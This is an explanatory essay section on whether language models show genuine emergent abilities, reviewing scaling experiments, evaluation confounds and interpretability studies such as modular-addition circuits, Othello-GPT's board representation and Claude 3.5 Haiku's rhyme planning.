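Developers of large models usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

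At many sizes, the training runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the accuracy of those runs. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and could mistake this for a threshold. There is also a 16% chance of the opposite result.

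The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. No run succeeded below a minimum number of layers and attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer), but this minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The researchers found something similar in larger models. They replaced some of the last weights in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with random ones and trained 80 versions of each on news mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the data, the half-billion-parameter versions split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions scored around 25% or better. Much of this apparent ability was modest, because the models scoring near 0% had failed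 to answer in the multiple-choice format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the training of ten versions of each of five language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence that started to repeat, and the model had to supply the last item. Every version of the two largest models learned to do this, but some versions of the smaller models never did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average, though versions of the same size learned it at quite different times.

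In these runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, typically 1,000 training steps apart. The answer was a single token and the score was continuous, so neither of Schaeffer's explanations applies. Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The model had learned a way to find the relevant earlier tokens. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. Some jumps are therefore real, at least in small models and simple tasks.

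### In-context learning and practice at the test

Another explanation is that the gains are real but don't each reflect a separate new ability. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that most of the tests put examples in the prompt, so they measure in-context learning as well as the ability they are named for. A model that gets better at picking up patterns from examples will improve at many tasks at once. Instruction tuning also complicates the tests, because it can raise a model's scores on tasks that weren't part of the tuning. Lu and colleagues conclude that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

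If they are right, there are fewer new abilities than Wei's list suggests. This does little to support the deflationary claim, though, because inferring a new rule from a few examples is itself adaptive behaviour.

Models also differ in how much their training resembled the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". A model trained on multiple-choice exams has an advantage even if its training data didn't include the actual questions. To remove this advantage, they trained every model on the same relevant data before testing. Most of the jumps then disappeared, including some that the scoring rule couldn't explain, and MMLU scores started to rise at much smaller model sizes. The small models had evidently learned some of the answers but not how to take the exam. This probably also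 partly explains Du's threshold on the two exams, though it seems a less natural explanation for the word problems.

### Forecasting jumps from smaller models

If scoring rules and small tests hide early progress, better measurements should make jumps easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several attempts. In one, called PassUntil, researchers let a small model retry a problem until it succeeds. This method can measure a success rate of 1 in 10,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and the growth of such rates helps predict how a larger model will do. Other researchers train small models a little on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and then extrapolate to larger models.

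The average loss covers every token, but most tokens have little to do with any particular task. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) therefore gives more weight to the tokens that matter for the task, and reports that this makes larger models' scores predictable from smaller models.

These methods don't yet provide a general way to forecast abilities. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks only models trained with a lot of computation beat chance, which limits what researchers can learn from small models. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), forecasts of task performance have been much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. Instruction tuning and other training after pretraining also cause large differences between models pretrained with similar amounts of computation.

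Looking inside the network may help predict when a single training run will produce an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and tried to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction depends on an attention head that looks back one token, and when this head formed predicted almost perfectly which runs would acquire induction sooner (a rank correlation of 0.977). It typically gave a warning of about 15% of the training run. But this is a preprint by one author, and the method works only if researchers already know what the ability depends on, which they don't for most abilities of large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent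 abilities as contested.

### From a curve to a mechanism

Even a perfectly measured jump wouldn't establish emergence in Krakauer's sense, which requires a few high-level variables that predict what the system does. The digit-reading network showed a jump when Schaeffer and colleagues required it to classify ten images in a row correctly, but no new high-level variable had appeared inside it.

Emergence also doesn't require a jump. On the ring road from the previous section, the average speed falls from 0.67 places per step with six vans to 0.43 with seven and 0.25 with eight. The decline is gradual, and the number of vans predicts the speed equally well throughout.

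Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models perform better but that he knew of no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That is fair for the jumps he studied, but a smooth curve isn't evidence against emergence. If a test covers 100 skills and models acquire each one abruptly at a different size, the average score will rise smoothly. In Zhao's addition experiment, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, even though each run either produced a method that worked for longer numbers or didn't.

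A smooth curve also doesn't show that a model merely interpolates between sums it has seen. A pupil who uses a general method for addition but sometimes forgets to carry will improve gradually with practice. OpenAI's researchers checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums by searching its training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test, and found only 17. They noticed that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. These findings suggest unreliable calculation more than a lookup table, regardless of whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually.

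## Evidence from inside trained networks

To find the high-level variables that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, researchers have to examine the numbers inside a trained network.

### Reading a variable and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's internal activity. If the probe works on new examples, the activity contains information about the variable, but the network may not use that information. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the courier's network that outputs 1 if the parcel is red, and give it an output weight of 0. A probe could then predict perfectly whether a parcel is red, although colour has no effect on the price.

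An intervention tests for such an effect by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes. For a 3 km trip, the courier network's second hidden unit outputs 1 and the price is 6 euros. Setting that unit to 0 lowers the price to 3 euros, while changing the colour unit doesn't affect the price. Setting a unit to 0 is one form of ablation, which means removing a component to see what it does.

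A powerful probe can also compute a variable itself from traces of the input in the network's activations. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the trained network and on one with random weights, then compare the two probes' accuracy.

### Addition by rotation

The clearest case is a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the equivalent of a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input did not indicate that 7 comes after 6. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

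They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. The identities then give

cos(sum) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

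sin(sum) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores every number by the cosine of its angular distance from the sum. The number 2 scores 1, the number 3 scores 0.87, and the number 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart and get nearly the same score. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 turns the hand by about 45° on the first, and by 112°, 131°, 134° and 166° on the others. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer one too high totals about −2.

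Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with ablations. The network has 512 hidden units, but its output depends almost entirely on ten combinations of their activity, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The error on the task halved when they discarded everything except these ten combinations, and the network did worse than guessing when they discarded only these ten. Once the ten values are known, the activities of the 512 individual units add almost nothing to a prediction of the output, so this is a coarse-graining of the kind Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

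For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network mostly memorised the answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it increasingly used the circles for sums it had already memorised, while its results on new sums barely changed. Training also penalised large weights, which favoured the circles because they need smaller weights than thousands of stored answers do. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the stored answers faded and accuracy on new sums rose sharply, although the mechanism behind the rise had been growing for thousands of passes.

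This network isn't "just interpolating" in two of the three senses. It fitted its training data exactly both when it had memorised the answers and after it had learned to add, so an exact fit doesn't distinguish memorising from adding. Every new pair of symbols also lies outside the convex hull of the training pairs. The circles weren't in the data, and finding them was the hard part, though a critic could still say that the network interpolates on them. The method is still narrow because it covers only the 113 symbols the network was trained on, while people who understand addition can handle new numbers.

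Other networks may use other methods, even for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms for modular addition.

Researchers can also miss a compact method by analysing a network in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked messy because they had been analysed as if they were adding. The network converts each number to an exponent and adds the exponents, as people once did with logarithm tables. For example, after division by 7, 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, so 2 × 6 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. The network's activity is simple when described in terms of these exponents. A failure to find structure is therefore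 weak evidence that there is none. However, the researchers in this case had the advantage of already understanding multiplication.

### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 8 × 8 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of symbols for squares, with no picture of the board and no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours.

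After training, the model's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time at Othello-GPT's best layer, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, which suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in some complicated form.

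Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a linear probe on a network trained on Othello games to test whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, against about 75% for a linear probe for colour. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. No linear rule can compute colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, just as none can compute whether a staircase light is on from the positions of its two switches. This helps explain the difference in accuracy.

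To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity until one disc changed colour in the probe's output. They then compared the network's top choices with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The two lists differed by 2.68 moves on average without the change and by 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where the difference fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer.

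Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless say there is only weak evidence that the board causes the network's predictions. That is hard to reconcile with these interventions, especially the ones with impossible boards, where the network couldn't have been retrieving a similar game from its training data.

Their other doubt, about how compact the model is, has more support. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes many local rules inside the network. One is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. The report also describes individual units, in three of the layers, that detect about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, almost perfectly in each case.

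In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by trying to predict each unit's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. This worked reasonably well for 913 of the 2,048 units in one late layer. They then switched off the units that detect a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of moving to the square almost vanished in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. The units do roughly what you would expect from the questions, but in most positions something else in the network keeps the move's probability from vanishing.

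The network may rely partly on shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing the state of the board.

Readers of the interim report objected that even a general algorithm might look like this inside a transformer. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay up to 60 moves one after another and has to do many small checks in parallel. A computer running a short program to find legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and someone who saw only the checks might not recognise the program.

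This objection explains why the network's calculations are spread out, but it doesn't show that they come from one general rule. Othello-GPT represents the position compactly, with three possible values for each square, but apparently works it out and uses it in a much less compact way. The claim that the network is "just interpolating" may be roughly right if it means combining many local rules, but it is false if it means continuing games that resemble earlier ones. A person who knows the rule for trapping discs can play on a 10 × 10 board, whereas Othello-GPT has no symbols for the extra squares and would probably have to learn new detectors for them.

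In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven larger language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

### Planning ahead

Othello-GPT needs to know only the present position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that the network represents the best future moves as well as the present one, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This program therefore seems to do at least some looking ahead, rather than relying only on familiar positions.

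Language models can do something similar when they write verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They used a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that often correspond to something a person can name. They then traced how the features affected one another.

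Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

So the model had picked a likely ending and then chosen earlier words to reach it. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore plan ahead in practice as well as in theory. The result is weaker evidence about interpolation, because the training data must contain many rhyming couplets, and a good rhyme may be an ordinary combination of familiar parts.

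### Two paths to a sum

The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, giving roughly 92. Another group computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Neither path would be enough alone. The estimate is the kind of smooth approximation that critics mean by curve fitting. The other path resembles a table of digit pairs, but such a table needs only 100 entries to give the last digit of any sum of two numbers, however long they are. The researchers also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that didn't look like a sum, such as a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The model therefore reuses a general part in new settings, although its whole method is less tidy than the one children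 learn at school.

When asked how it had got 95, the model gave the usual human explanation of carrying the 1, but the researchers had found a different method inside it. A chatbot's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence on either side of this debate.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many texts have a fixed line width, and to continue one correctly a model has to predict when a new line starts. The model receives tokens, not individual letters, so it must add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line. It must also infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. If lines hold 40 characters and the current one has 35, there is room for a space and "cat" but not for a space and "elephant".

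In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. As the number of characters in the line rises, the model's activity moves along the curve that Scott Alexander mentions in his argument about levels. A similar curve represents the line's width. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the line is about to end. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word to predict whether the line will break. Changing the activity that represents the count changed where the model predicted a line break.

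This is a good example of a few high-level variables inside a commercial language model: the characters used, the width and the length of the next word. Together they predict what the model does better than the description "it continues the text in a typical way". Nobody gave the model these variables. However, the skill is limited and is constantly useful for predicting ordinary text, so we can't assume that the model handles rarer problems as neatly.

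### How much of a model these circuits cover

The Anthropic researchers say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it worked, it captured only part of the computation and didn't explain how attention selects which earlier tokens to use. The researchers published cases in which they had found something, so these cases show that such mechanisms exist, but we can't use them to estimate how much of the model's behaviour depends on those mechanisms.

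Krakauer and colleagues hold that language models do "more with more". In support, they quote the same researchers as saying that a faithful description of the model apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Such a graph, which maps which parts influence which, is the opposite of a compressed description.

A large graph doesn't by itself rule out a compact description, since a map of every collision between molecules in a glass of water would also be enormous. The test is whether a smaller description predicts the behaviour equally well. For the rhyme, a single planned word predicts much of the behaviour. In the line-break study, the mechanism was much more complicated to describe feature by feature than as curves, so some of the complexity came from the tools. But for the three quarters of prompts where the method gave little insight, nobody has shown that a short description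 exists. Krakauer and colleagues are right that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that one does.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can also contain readable variables and still lack a coherent picture of its domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks. On new journeys, all of them gave valid directions at least 96% of the time, and the models trained on unaltered shortest routes nearly always found the shortest route.

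The researchers then used a purely behavioural test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, a model with a coherent map should treat the same continuations as possible after either route. They also replaced some of the models' turns with other legal ones to simulate detours. The table gives the results for random detours.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Score for treating equivalent routes alike | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% of turns replaced | 50% of turns replaced |
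|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first two models behave as critics of neural networks would expect. They do very well on journeys like those in their training data, but a single wrong turn can make them fail. A courier who finds a bridge closed takes another street, whereas these models in that situation often direct the driver along streets that don't exist. The probe still found the right intersection more than nine times out of ten, so a successful probe isn't enough to show that a model has a usable map.

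The model trained on random walks could handle detours even when they replaced half of its turns. This is probably mainly because random walks, unlike shortest routes, include pointless turns and what happens after them. The model also had the most training data, but that probably matters less. The model with altered distances was just as large and was trained on about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, yet it handled detours no better. But a model can adapt well without having a fully coherent map. Even the random-walk model scored only 50% on the test of equivalent routes, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets.

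Experiments on Othello gave a similar result. A network trained on random games treated most move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it still played almost perfectly after moves were forced on it. A network trained on tournament games failed both tests. Tournament games cover far fewer positions because the players avoid bad moves, but the training set also contained far fewer of them.

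Vafa and colleagues also tested chatbots on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and it scored only 21% on this test. The best of the eight models scored 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026, but they show that a model can answer one kind of question perfectly and still be inconsistent on a closely related one.

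### From orbits to gravity

Newton's law of gravity is an instance of the inverse square law, which Krakauer and colleagues use as an example of doing more with less. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would learn Newton's law. They trained the network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. Then they trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the force at other points.

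A network that had learned Newton's law should need very few examples to predict forces. This one predicted them badly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. This fits Freeborn's hypothesis that networks often learn many locally reliable fragments.

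The result is evidence against the idea that accurate prediction must lead to a deep theory. It is weaker evidence that networks can't learn one, because predicting an orbit doesn't require any knowledge of forces. Kepler predicted orbits very well using ellipses, decades before Newton's theory of gravity. The modular addition network dropped its memorised answers because training penalised the large weights they needed, but the orbit network may have had no comparable pressure to move from ellipses to forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the force was still missing after training on 20 billion tokens, and looks for the cause in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of solution that its design and training favour.
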